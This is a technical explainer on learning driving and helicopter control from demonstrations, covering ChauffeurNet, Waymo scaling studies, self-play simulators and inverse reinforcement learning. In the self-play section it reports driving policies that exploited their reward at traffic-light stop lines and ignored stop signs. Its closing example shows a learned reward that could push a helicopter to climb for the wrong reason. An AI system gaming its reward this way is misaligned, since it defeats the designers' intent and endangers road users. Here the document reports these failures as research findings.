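A similar loss penalises overlap with anything that isn't road. On the original recordings alone, the network would soon have stopped learning from the collision loss, because the experts never collided and a network that predicts their positions well scores close to zero. The artificial collisions kept the collision loss useful, but the imitation loss rewarded the network for reproducing them. In the final version, Bansal and colleagues switched off the imitation losses for a random half of the examples, so the network learned from those examples only through the losses for outcomes.

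They tested five versions in closed loop, with 20 variations of each situation.

| Training | Hit the parked car | Recovered after starting off-centre |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | about half | none |
| With altered paths | about half | half |
| With altered paths and added losses | about half | half |
| The same, with half the weight on imitation | about half | all |
| The same, with imitation switched off for half the examples | 10% | all |

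The altered paths taught the network to recover, but on their own they did not improve how it handled the parked car. Behind a slow car, the final version twice tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road, and the version with half the weight on imitation did better. Twenty variations is a small test, and in some of them the car approached too fast for any driver to avoid the collision.

On 10,000 held-out examples of expert driving, the imitation-only network predicted the expert's path more accurately than the final version did, even though the final version drove much better. Bansal and colleagues also tested the final version in a real car, where it handled turns and stop signs, but they judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

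### A reward for the hardest scenes

ChauffeurNet's added losses compared the network's predictions with a recorded scene. Four years later, another Waymo team trained a policy by having it drive in a simulator. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) started from more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A car's path largely reveals how it was steered, so they could calculate the steering and acceleration that would have produced each recorded movement without needing logged steering angles.

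Lu and colleagues wanted to know how performance varies with the rarity of a situation. Rarity is hard to measure directly, so they used difficulty as a stand-in. People labelled about 86,000 segments according to whether Waymo's own planning software, driving the same scene in simulation, had a collision or near miss. A classifier trained on those labels then graded 4 million other segments, and the researchers took the hardest 1%, 10% and 50%.

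Their reward contains only two terms. If $d$ is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, the first is

$$R_{\text{collision}} = \min(d - 1,\ 0)$$

so the car loses points once it comes within a metre. The second takes away up to two points as the car nears or crosses the edge of the road. Nothing in the reward mentions traffic rules, comfort or getting anywhere. Imitation has to supply all of that, through an objective that adds the two sources together:

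$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{practice}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{recordings}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid o)\big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is slightly below one and makes later rewards count for less, while $\lambda$ sets the weight of imitation. The two averages are taken over different situations. The first covers whatever the policy gets into while practising, and the simulator can measure the distance to the nearest car there even if no human ever faced the same scene. The second weights each situation by how often it appears in the recordings, so an ordinary green light has a large influence on the policy and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a double-parked van has almost none. As a result, the policy drives like a person in situations with many recordings and follows the reward in situations with few.

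The results mostly fit this account. The table gives the percentage of ten-second runs in which the car collided or left the road, after training on the hardest 10% of segments. "Imitation with practice" is MGAIL, which trains in the simulator but is rewarded only for resembling human drivers.

| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest half | Ordinary mix | Route covered, ordinary mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
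| Behaviour cloning | 5.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 98% |
| Imitation with practice | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 5.6 | 71% |
| Imitation plus reward | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 88% |

On the hardest 1%, adding the reward cut failures by 38% compared with imitation with practice, the better of the two imitation methods, and by 55% compared with behaviour cloning. The advantage over imitation with practice shrank to about 20% on the hardest half, and on the ordinary mix the combined method failed slightly more often. It also covered less of the route, as expected, since the reward did not include progress. A small extra reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a large increase in failures.

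Other road users in the simulator repeated their recorded movements and could not react, so a car that braked where the human hadn't might get hit from behind. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of each method by cause and found 15 of this kind for the combined method and six for imitation with practice. The combined method's gain in safety may therefore be somewhat larger than the table suggests.

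Training on harder recordings reduced failures about as much as adding the reward did. Behaviour cloning on all 6.4 million segments failed in 9.7% of the hardest scenes. With only 400,000 hard segments, it failed in 5.8%. With only the 40,000 hardest, it failed in 7.7%, while the combined method trained on the same 40,000 failed in 3.6%.

### Half a million hours

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when recordings are plentiful. They used only driving by Waymo's safety drivers, the professionals who sit at the wheel of its test cars, and excluded every mile that the cars drove partly or wholly by themselves. Their dataset contains 59.8 million 30-second segments from nearly 6 million drives and covers 5.6 million miles in cities such as San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

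The total is about 500,000 hours in the paper's abstract but 447,000 in a table. Multiplying the number of segments by 30 seconds gives 498,000 hours, which matches the abstract, and the lower figure is unexplained. Even 447,000 hours is 51 years, about 300 times the driving data used for ChauffeurNet and about 50 times the largest teleoperated robot dataset in Goldberg's comparison.

The models resembled language models. Each received five seconds of history for a scene and predicted the next eleven seconds of movement for eight road users at once, as a sequence of tokens that each stood for a small displacement. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 of them, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, on seven budgets of computation. For each budget they found the model size that gave the lowest prediction error. The error $L$ at that size fell with the budget $C$ as

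$$L(C) = aC^{b} + L_\infty$$

where $b$ is negative. This is a power law, in which each tenfold increase in computation removes the same fraction of the remaining error, plus a floor $L_\infty$ that more computation can't lower. Language models follow the same kind of curve. The floor may reflect real unpredictability, since nobody can know whether the car ahead will turn. It may also come from the data. Each segment yielded about nine overlapping training examples, so the 541 million examples contain much less than 541 million examples' worth of information, and the models saw only a limited description of each scene.

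Models with lower prediction error also drove better. Baniodeh and colleagues briefly retrained the models to follow a route, then had each one drive through 30-second simulated scenes chosen to be interesting and varied. Some of the surrounding traffic replayed recordings, and some reacted to the model's driving. Failures fell steadily as the training budget grew, though the researchers caution that their budgets span too narrow a range to establish a power law for failures.

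ChauffeurNet had produced the opposite result, with the more accurate predictor driving worse. But its versions were trained to do different things, while Baniodeh and colleagues changed only the scale. Their definition of failure also favours agreement between the two measures. A run fails if the car collides, or if it gets much further or much less far than the human driver did. A policy that predicts human driving well will do well on the last two conditions almost by definition.

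The most surprising finding was that, for the same amount of training computation, the best driving model has about one-fiftieth as many parameters as the best language model. Training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of data, so the driving model processes something like 50 times as much data. With ten times the computation, the best driving model is about four times as large and trains on nearly three times as many examples. On this evidence, training a driving model well takes more recorded data for a given amount of computation than training a language model does.

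Baniodeh and colleagues hypothesize that most driving is too uneventful to teach a model much. If nearly every segment shows a car going straight, a model needs a great many of them to see enough unprotected left turns. They did not test this by training on a more eventful mixture. Driving may also require less stored knowledge than language and more spatial reasoning, which would call for smaller models however eventful the data was. Or text may be the exception, because language needed the largest models in earlier work they cite on images, video and other media. Lu and colleagues found earlier that training on a sixteenth as many segments gave better driving when those segments were hard, which supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

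Crash statistics show how rare the missing events are. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres for drivers in the United States, and one crash of any kind per 24,800 kilometres as a high estimate for San Francisco. At those rates, Waymo's 5.6 million miles (9 million kilometres) would include between 11 and about 360 crashes, though its safety drivers presumably crash less often than other people. Crashes also show what not to do, so the useful demonstrations are of drivers narrowly avoiding one.

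A fleet also collects demonstrations from everyone else on the road, with no extra driving, because its sensors track them. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the other road users and tested them on the Waymo car. In this test, ten miles of other people's driving were as useful as two to three miles recorded from the safety driver. Waymo's own cars recorded all of it on the same streets, so footage from elsewhere might be less useful. Still, the other drivers include careless ones, who get into trouble that a professional avoids.

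### Whose driving to copy

Waymo used only safety drivers for the sake of quality, a choice few others can make. Its half a million hours are private. One open alternative is L2D (Learning to Drive), which the German company Yaak and the AI platform Hugging Face released in 2025. It holds over 5,000 hours from driving-school cars, about a ninetieth of Waymo's collection.

L2D keeps recordings of instructors separate from recordings of learners, so a developer can train on the instructors alone and avoid copying beginners' mistakes. The learners' drives may also be valuable because they show drivers drifting towards the kerb and then correcting, a sequence that Pomerleau and ChauffeurNet had to create artificially. Behaviour cloning would copy the drift along with the correction, so someone would first have to mark where the mistake ends and the recovery begins.

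A car that perfectly copies a good driver might still not please its passenger. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?*, Basu and colleagues (2017) recorded people driving in a simulator and later had them ride in simulated cars with several driving styles, including their own. The participants preferred a more defensive style than their own. They also tended to choose the style they believed was theirs, although they actually drove more aggressively.

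Passengers in a simulator can't get hurt, so real riders may want something different. But the result is still a problem for both imitation and inverse reinforcement learning, because these people wanted to be driven more cautiously than they drove. More hours of their driving would only describe the wrong style more precisely. The caution they preferred would also count against the car in a test that treats making much less progress than a human driver as a failure.

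### Self-play: practising without demonstrations

A simulator might produce the important moments that the recordings lack. In self-play, one policy controls all the cars in a simulated town and improves by reinforcement learning. Early on, the cars crash constantly. As they improve, each one faces better-driven traffic, and near misses that a fleet might record once a year happen all the time.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) demonstrated this at scale with GIGAFLOW. Its policy trained on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, about 180 times the distance in Waymo's study, none of it driven by humans. Each simulated car received its own random weights for factors such as safety, comfort and progress, so the traffic included both timid and pushy drivers. The paper reports that the trained policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between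 incidents. This figure can't be compared with human crash rates, because a simulated road lacks much of what causes real crashes. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that GIGAFLOW used only synthetic maps and the same physical model for the movement of all road users.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to build on GIGAFLOW's ideas for use in Tartu, Estonia. The policies were trained only on a map of Tartu and fell short of GIGAFLOW's results on two standard tests, CARLA and Waymax. They ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too much on other cars giving way, a habit that makes sense when every other driver is a copy of the same policy. Because it used a single training map, the experiment was not a strict replication, but it illustrates how self-play removes the need for demonstrations while making the policy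 depend entirely on the reward and the simulator.

GIGAFLOW's policy also read the exact position of every nearby car from the simulator, whereas a real car has to estimate those positions from sensor data. Two 2026 projects address this by teaching driving first and vision afterwards.

In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) built a fast simulator called Gigapixel, which draws cars as boxes, lanes as strips and traffic lights as small spheres. Training has three stages.

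1. A small teacher policy learns by self-play with direct access to all positions, over 25 billion steps of simulated driving.
2. A larger student policy sees only the drawn pictures and controls every car. In each situation that the students reach, the teacher supplies the path it would take from there. This is DAgger with a machine as the expert. With a small test network, it reached a fixed standard of driving in about 3,000 times fewer steps than trial and error from the pictures did.
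3. The part of the student that processes images then learns to handle real photographs. It trains on pairs, each a camera frame and Gigapixel's drawing of the same scene, until both produce the same internal description. The part that plans the driving stays fixed.

Rowe and colleagues tested their policy on HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator reconstructed from real streets. Its score runs from 0 to 100 and combines avoiding collisions, staying on the road, comfort and completing the route. Their policy scored 38.5, against 35.7 for the same network trained on human driving. With a simpler planner the gap was wider, 33.2 against 20.7. In the most extreme scenes, where other cars try to cause a crash, the human-trained network scored higher, 32.5 against 21.6. Rowe and colleagues attribute this to the human-trained network's speed, which let it outrun the attackers, while their own policy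 gave way and got stuck. When the two networks collided with something, the human-trained one was travelling at 5.3 metres per second on average and theirs at 2.0.

Training on human driving plus synthetic recoveries did nearly as well as self-play on HUGSIM, scoring 38.1. It scored higher than self-play on NAVSIM-v2, 54.7 to 50.1, although the recovery data was selected partly by that benchmark's own score. The idea behind ChauffeurNet's altered paths therefore remains competitive, at least for anyone who has recordings of human driving.

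*TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the company Applied Intuition, followed a similar plan. The teacher drove 2.4 billion simulated kilometres in 96 hours on 16 graphics processors. The researchers then froze its planning component and trained a vision system to supply its input. On HUGSIM, which scores driving from 0 to 1, the camera-driven policy scored 0.490, compared with 0.452 for the best earlier method and 0.520 for the teacher, which did not use cameras. Xiong and colleagues changed how the score measures risk, comfort and distance, so their results can't be compared with those of Rowe and colleagues. Their policy was also beaten in the most extreme scenes, by 0.150 to 0.255, again because it was cautious and failed to finish the route.

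Both projects still depend partly on people. Rowe and colleagues started their simulations from 335,000 recorded scenes in nuPlan, a public driving dataset, and had pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements. For self-play, Xiong and colleagues took only maps from nuPlan and placed the cars by computer, but they needed 1.83 million paired nuPlan frames, about 51 hours, to train the vision system. Neither project used human driving as the correct answer for training. Xiong and colleagues checked this by collecting frames from a car that took random actions, and the final scores were broadly similar. They collected those frames in the same simulator they used for the test, which probably made the task easier.

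The simulators also leave things out. Gigapixel has no weather, debris or unusual obstacles. In *TerraTransfer* the policy never sees brake lights or hand signals, has little experience of pedestrians and cyclists, and hasn't learned complicated rules of priority at traffic lights. *SHRED* (2026) addresses part of this by training cars, pedestrians and cyclists together without recorded traffic, each with their own way of moving and their own rewards.

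Recordings of human driving capture the conventions that driving depends on, such as how long to wait before edging out, which even a better simulator might not reproduce. Simulated cars can settle on conventions that no human shares. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that a policy trained this way may behave unpredictably around people, and uses a large model trained on human driving to keep self-play close to what people do. Xiong and colleagues found that their teacher's pattern of speeds and accelerations was the least human part of its driving.

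Much less human data may be enough for this purpose than for imitation. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports results from adding small amounts of human demonstration to self-play. With 100 training maps, half an hour of human driving raised one of its two driving scores from 0.60 to 0.72. Three hours raised it only to 0.66, and the same odd pattern appeared with ten maps. Increasing the number of maps from 100 to 50,000, with no demonstrations, raised the score to 0.91, so in this test more varied roads helped more than either amount of human driving.

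## The Stanford helicopter: learning a goal from one pilot's few flights

Aerobatic pilots are far fewer than drivers and rarely record how they move the controls, so researchers who wanted to teach a machine to fly had to arrange the demonstrations themselves.

*Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, 1992) was an early attempt that used a flight simulator, where a crash does no damage. The researchers modified the simulator to log a person's control movements. Three pilots each flew the same flight plan 30 times, which gave about 90,000 examples of a situation paired with an action. A program turned the examples into decision trees, which choose a control setting by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about measurements such as height and speed. With these trees as its autopilot, the simulated plane could complete the flight plan.

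Ninety flights by three pilots are less than three times as useful as 30 flights by one, because pilots fly the same turn differently. Suppose one pilot starts a turn early and banks gently, while another starts late and banks hard. At the same point, the first is already banking and the second is still flying level, so the combined records contain two correct actions for one situation. A program trained on them may learn a bank that suits neither turn, or enter the turn like one pilot and leave it like the other. Sammut and colleagues therefore had to treat each pilot's records separately.

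Later researchers found that such autopilots coped badly with noise and changed conditions. Some had the program first learn what the pilot was trying to achieve at each stage, and then learn which actions would achieve it. A group at Stanford University took a similar approach with a real helicopter.

### One pilot, ten attempts

Pieter Abbeel, Adam Coates, Andrew Ng and their colleagues flew radio-controlled helicopters that were about 1.4 metres long and weighed about five kilograms. Garett Oku, who had built the aircraft, flew the demonstrations. According to Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly*, he could fly aerobatics with a helicopter he had never seen before.

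Only exceptional pilots can fly the hardest manoeuvres the group wanted, so hiring many more demonstrators was hardly an option. Learning from scratch by trial and error wasn't an option on the real aircraft either, because one mistake near the ground can wreck it. The group also couldn't simply practise in a simulator, as the self-play projects did for cars, because no textbook model predicts a helicopter's motion from its dimensions. The model they fitted to flight data was good near level flight, but in violent manoeuvres its error in vertical acceleration reached three times the acceleration of gravity.

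Even Oku couldn't fly the manoeuvres perfectly. His helicopter wandered across the field during flips that were meant to stay in place, and no two of his loops had the same shape. Writing down the ideal path by hand was no easier, because a helicopter has to be physically able to follow it.

In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) report that their pilot flew for 20 minutes to provide data for a crude model of the aircraft, which they then used for every manoeuvre. He flew each new manoeuvre, or each complete airshow, about ten times, and the researchers kept the best five or so. Teaching the helicopter something new took less than an hour.

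### Averaging flights that don't line up

Averaging five flawed flights moment by moment fails badly because their timing can differ. In a tic-toc, the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings quickly backward and forward, like an upside-down pendulum. If two recordings are half a beat apart, one helicopter leans forward whenever the other leans back, and their average is a helicopter standing motionless on its tail, which no helicopter can do.

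Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, instead treated each recording as a distorted copy of a single path that the pilot intended and never quite flew. Write $y^k_j$ for what the instruments recorded at moment $j$ of flight $k$, and $z_t$ for moment $t$ of the intended path. They assumed that

$$y^k_j = z_{\tau^k_j} + d^k_j + \text{noise}$$

Here $\tau^k_j$ is the point of the intended path that the pilot had reached at that moment, which allows for his being early or late. The term $d^k_j$ is slow drift across the field. The intended path also has to obey the physics:

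$$z_{t+1} = f(z_t) + b_t + \text{noise}$$

where $f$ is the crude model of the aircraft and $b_t$ corrects the errors that the model makes at the same point in every flight.

The algorithm knows neither the path nor the timing at the start, so it works them out in turn.

1. It starts from a rough guess at both.
2. It holds the path fixed and finds the best timing for each flight. The path has twice as many steps as an average recording, and each recorded moment moves one, two or three steps along it. A flight can therefore run at half the usual pace in one place and one and a half times the usual pace in another.
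3. It holds the timing fixed and finds the most probable path, given all the flights and the physics. It also re-estimates how noisy the recordings are.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the answers settle.

The researchers also told the algorithm that the helicopter should stay in one place during flips, rolls and tic-tocs, and in one vertical plane during loops. They allowed a margin of error in each case, because no real helicopter can flip while staying exactly in place.

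This works to the extent that the pilot's mistakes differ from flight to flight. If five flights each stray by about two metres in unrelated directions, their average strays by only about 0.9 metres ($2/\sqrt{5}$). If the pilot flattens the top of every loop, averaging doesn't remove the error, and the algorithm treats the flattened loop as the intended one unless someone supplies a correction. Oku's errors seem to have mostly varied between flights, since the inferred loops came out rounder and more consistent than the ones he flew, even though nobody had specified that loops should be round.

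Lining up the flights also improved the model of the aircraft. A helicopter's motion depends on the air that its rotor has already stirred up, and no instrument on board measures that air. But at the same point of the same manoeuvre, the air is probably doing much the same thing each time. Coates and colleagues fitted a separate model for each moment $t$ of the path, in which data from another moment $t'$ had the weight

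$$e^{-(t-t')^2/\sigma^2}$$

with $\sigma$ between one and two seconds. If $\sigma$ is one second, data from a second away count for 37% and data from two seconds away for 2%.

A simple reward then penalised distance from the intended path, departures from the intended controls, and abrupt changes in the controls. Twenty times a second, a computer on the ground used this reward and the fitted models to work out the best controls for the next two seconds.

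A policy cloned from so few flights would probably have had ALVINN's problem of having no recoveries to learn from, but the helicopter could calculate its own way back. During a tic-toc in a wind of about 20 miles an hour, a gust once pushed it so far off course that it had to turn 90 degrees to return to its position, which it did. The demonstrations had provided the goal and much of the physics, enough to work out a recovery even if the pilot had never demonstrated it.

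### Flying better than the demonstrator

Before this method, the group specified the helicopter's target paths by hand. Using such paths, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) reported the first autonomous flips and rolls at low speed in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, along with two kinds of funnel, in which the helicopter circles with its nose or tail pointing inwards. The funnels were as good as the expert's, but the group later described the flips and rolls as novice-level. They also tried repeatedly to write a path for the tic-toc and failed.

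Following a path inferred from demonstrations, the helicopter flew the tic-toc on the first attempt. In the rolls, the spread of its position fell from about 4.6 metres with the 2006 method to about 2.3. It also flew a non-stop airshow that included loops, stall-turns, tic-tocs and the hurricane, a fast backward funnel. Its typical distance from the intended path was 3.29 metres on the first run and fell to 1.75 metres after the researchers added data from the helicopter's own flights to the model.

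Oku, the pilot, agreed that the computer flew better than he had in his demonstrations. The published plots support him, since the autonomous flights lie closer to the target path than his do. But the algorithm generated that path, the plots show only three demonstrations per task, and no outside judge scored the flights. The most precise comparisons are with the group's earlier controller, not with Oku. The evidence indicates that the helicopter flew more consistently than he did, and probably better by his own standards.

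Two later manoeuvres used even less of the pilot's flying. One was auto-rotation, the emergency landing after an engine failure, in which air flowing up through the rotor keeps it turning. The researchers took the descent speeds from the pilot's demonstrations. For the last part of the landing, they slowed down his best attempt so that the helicopter would end with no sideways speed. The helicopter landed this way 25 times without damage.

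The other manoeuvre was chaos, often considered the hardest in aerobatics, in which the helicopter flips repeatedly in place while spinning about its vertical axis. Abbeel and colleagues needed no demonstration of it. They took the path of the rotor disc from demonstrations of ordinary flips, set the controller to disregard which way the nose pointed, and made the body spin at 320 degrees a second. They could do this because they understood which part of a flip mattered. A cloned policy would not have let them separate the rotor's motion from the rest.

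### Inferring the reward itself

For the airshows, the researchers chose in advance to reward the helicopter for staying close to a given path. This works for a loop, which should look the same every time, but not for motorway driving, where traffic differs on every trip and a driver who repeated yesterday's path could hit another car. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had made this point before the aerobatic flights and proposed a way to learn a more general reward from demonstrations.

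They start from features, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that describe a situation, such as whether the car has just hit something or is in the right-hand lane. The reward in situation $s$ is a weighted sum of them:

$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s)$$

A person chooses the $k$ features $\phi$, and the weights $w$ are unknown. For any policy $\pi$, the feature expectations are the average totals that the features reach over a run,

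$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big]$$

with later moments discounted by $\gamma$. The expected score of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, so two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same score whatever the weights are. If the learner matches the expert's averages, it does as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, even if nobody ever finds out what that standard was.

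The algorithm searches for such a policy as follows.

1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations by averaging over the demonstrations.
2. Start with an arbitrary policy and work out its feature expectations.
3. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
4. If that margin is tiny, stop.
5. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 3.

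At the end, a person can pick the most satisfactory policy from the collection, or the algorithm can choose one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the averages close to the expert's.

Abbeel and Ng tested this on a simulated motorway, where one of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. Some were deliberately bad. In one, he drove off the right side of the road and came back on to hit cars in the right-hand lane. In another, he stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, crashing into any that were ahead. The collision feature averaged 0.06 in both demonstrations, but the algorithm gave collisions a weight of 0.108 for the first style and only 0.009 for the second, where it gave the large positive weight to the middle lane. The learned policies reproduced all five styles, as far as the researchers could judge by watching.

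These weights make sense, but the method guarantees only the policy's performance, not that it will find sensible weights or recover the true reward. It also has to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem every time it reaches step 5.

### A bound of 1.2 million demonstrations

The remaining question is how many demonstrations it takes to estimate the expert's averages. Abbeel and Ng proved that the learned policy will score within $\varepsilon$ of the expert, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of demonstrations $m$ satisfies

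$$m \geq \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

Take 10 features, a discount of 0.9, an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05:

$$m \geq \frac{20}{(0.1 \times 0.1)^2}\ln\frac{20}{0.05} = 200{,}000 \times 5.99 \approx 1.2\ \text{million}$$

At ten flights per manoeuvre, the Stanford pilot was short by a factor of about 120,000.

The proof shows where the number comes from. Multiply each feature's discounted total by $1-\gamma$, so that it lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, says that the average over $m$ demonstrations is wrong by more than $\tau$ with probability at most $2e^{-2\tau^2 m}$. With $k$ features, the chance that any of them is wrong by that much is at most $2ke^{-2\tau^2 m}$. To keep the combined error small enough, the proof needs

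$$\tau = \frac{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}{2\sqrt{k}}$$

which is 0.0016 here. Every one of the ten averages has to be right to within about a sixth of a percentage point.

That standard is strict. With a discount of 0.9, a run can earn at most 10 points, so an error of 0.1 is 1% of the maximum. Accepting an error of 10% lowers the requirement to about 12,000 demonstrations, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the error. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many demonstrations, compared with only twice as many under Foster and colleagues' bound for cloning a deterministic expert.

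Hoeffding's inequality also has to hold for the most erratic possible demonstrator, whose averages jump between 0 and 1 from one run to the next. A competent pilot varies far less. Suppose the averages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01 between flights. An ordinary statistical calculation then shows that about four flights are enough, still allowing an error of 10% of the maximum. Hoeffding's bound is the number of flights that suffices when we know nothing about the expert, but we usually know a good deal.

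A long demonstration also contains more information than the formula accounts for. The two minutes of driving counted as a single run, but they contained 1,200 moments and many separate encounters with other cars. And a policy often doesn't need precise averages, because one way of behaving is clearly best under any plausible weights.

Abbeel and Ng's other experiment fits this explanation. It used a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried rewards. Moves went astray 30% of the time. With 64 features and a discount of 0.99, guaranteeing a result within 1% of the maximum would take about 10 million demonstrations under the bound. In practice, a few were enough to approach the expert's performance. A program that copied the expert's action in squares it had seen, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more. Telling the algorithm in advance which regions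 carried rewards reduced the number further. But the expert was in fact maximising a weighted sum of the chosen features, and the algorithm had an exact model of the grid.

The airshow method depended even less on the bound. The researchers had fixed the form of the reward, so they needed to estimate only the path, not a long list of unknown weights. They also used part of their data to learn how the helicopter moves, which Abbeel and Ng assume is already known in their formula.

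### Two rewards that fit every flight

A learner can match the expert closely and still be wrong about what the expert wants. Suppose a pilot has to fly a helicopter from one side of a field to the other. Flying straight across takes 20 seconds, and going around the edge takes 30. In all ten recorded flights, the field is empty and the pilot flies straight across.

Reward A takes off one point per second. Reward B does the same and also takes off 50 points for flying over a person.

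| Situation | Reward | Straight across | Round the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty field | A | −20 | −30 |
| Empty field | B | −20 | −30 |
| Spectator in the field | A | −20 | −30 |
| Spectator in the field | B | −70 | −30 |

Both rewards fit all ten flights perfectly. But if a spectator walks onto the field, a helicopter trained on reward A flies over her head, while one trained on reward B flies around her.

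One flight with a spectator would answer the question, but a small collection probably won't include one. If a spectator is present on one day in twenty, the chance of having no flight with a spectator is 60% for ten flights on different days and less than 1% for a hundred.

The example is consistent with Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, which only covers the conditions in which the expert flew. Over an empty field, the expert and the learner both have an average of zero for flying over people, so they score the same under A and B. The guarantee doesn't cover a field with someone in it, even though a learned reward is supposed to help in new situations.

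Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already worked out exactly which rewards fit a given policy. Call the expert's action in every state $a_1$. Let $P_{a_1}$ be the table of probabilities with which that action leads from each state to each other state, and $P_a$ the same table for some alternative. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* presents their result, a list of rewards $R$, one for each state, makes the expert's policy optimal if and only if, for every alternative $a$,

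$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \geq 0$$

with $I$ the identity matrix. The part $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ lists the long-run score from each state if the expert's policy continues. The condition therefore requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to states at least as good as those the alternative leads to.

Many rewards satisfy this, since doubling one of them or adding two together gives another. Ng and Russell preferred those that make the expert's action better than the next best by a wide margin and that have small values in most states. These preferences are sensible, but they come from the researchers rather than the expert.

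The condition assumes the expert's whole policy is known, so it describes what remains undetermined after unlimited recording in one environment. A few flights leave even more undetermined, because they don't show what the expert would do in many states.

### Treating lapses as information

Choosing a reward by margin works awkwardly with a real person, who sometimes takes the worse route. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which expects such lapses. Many patterns of behaviour have the same average features as the demonstrations. The method picks the most random of them, so that it reads no preference into the recordings beyond what the averages require. If actions have predictable results, the probability of a flight $\xi$ with total features $f(\xi)$ is then

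$$P(\xi) \propto e^{w \cdot f(\xi)}$$

This assumes that the pilot is more likely to produce a better flight than a worse one, by a factor that depends only on the difference in reward. Under this assumption, flights with equal reward are equally likely.

Lapses then show how strong a preference is. If the pilot flies straight across eight times and round the edge twice, the best-fitting difference in reward is $\ln(8/2) = 1.39$. Since the routes differ by ten seconds, each extra second lowers the reward by about 0.14. If he flies straight across ten times out of ten, a larger difference always fits slightly better, so the best estimate is infinite. This happens often with few demonstrations, so practitioners usually add a penalty for large weights.

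Ziebart's group used more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from Pittsburgh taxis to learn which roads drivers prefer.

A later version, maximum causal entropy, handles chance events such as gusts of wind. It lets an action depend only on what has happened so far, because a pilot can't react to a gust before it arrives. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called this version the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

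The method doesn't protect the spectator. Training adjusts each feature's weight according to the difference between the feature's average in the demonstrations and its average under the current model. For flying over people, both averages are zero, so the weight stays at its starting value. If that value is zero, the method picks reward A.

Even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show what changes if the expert instead chooses with this kind of structured randomness. Many rewards still fit his behaviour in one environment, but his behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. If the budget for demonstrations is small, this is a reason to record the same pilot in varied conditions rather than record more flights in the same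 ones.

The assumption can also produce the wrong reward. Suppose the pilot went round the edge on those two flights because glare hid the landing spot. He cares about time as much as ever, but the learned reward gives delay very little penalty. A helicopter trained on that reward may then take too long when saving time conflicts with another goal.

### Ranking flawed demonstrations

Maximum-entropy methods try to explain what the demonstrator did, and a policy that reproduces the demonstrator's averages will usually be about as good as the demonstrator. In 2019, Daniel Brown and colleagues proposed using flawed demonstrations to work out which direction is better. Their method, T-REX, needs someone to rank the recordings from worst to best. A neural network gives each moment a reward, and $R(\xi)$ is the total for a recording. For each pair in which $\xi_b$ ranks above $\xi_a$, training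 minimises

$$-\log\frac{e^{R(\xi_b)}}{e^{R(\xi_a)} + e^{R(\xi_b)}}$$

which is small when the better recording has the higher total. Developers of language-model assistants learn rewards from comparisons in much the same way.

If a pilot attempts a flip on the spot three times and drifts six, four and two metres east, plain averaging puts the intended position four metres east. Given a ranking of the attempts from worst to best, a network can instead learn a reward that rises as drift falls. Training a policy on that reward pushes it towards no drift at all, which nobody demonstrated. On Atari games and simulated robots, policies trained this way often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration.

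T-REX can work with a poor demonstrator, provided that the ranking is mostly right and that whatever makes some attempts better than others would also make a new attempt better than the best one recorded. With few recordings, the second condition can easily fail. If the better flips also happened to be higher up, the network may learn to reward altitude, and reinforcement learning will then train the helicopter to climb.

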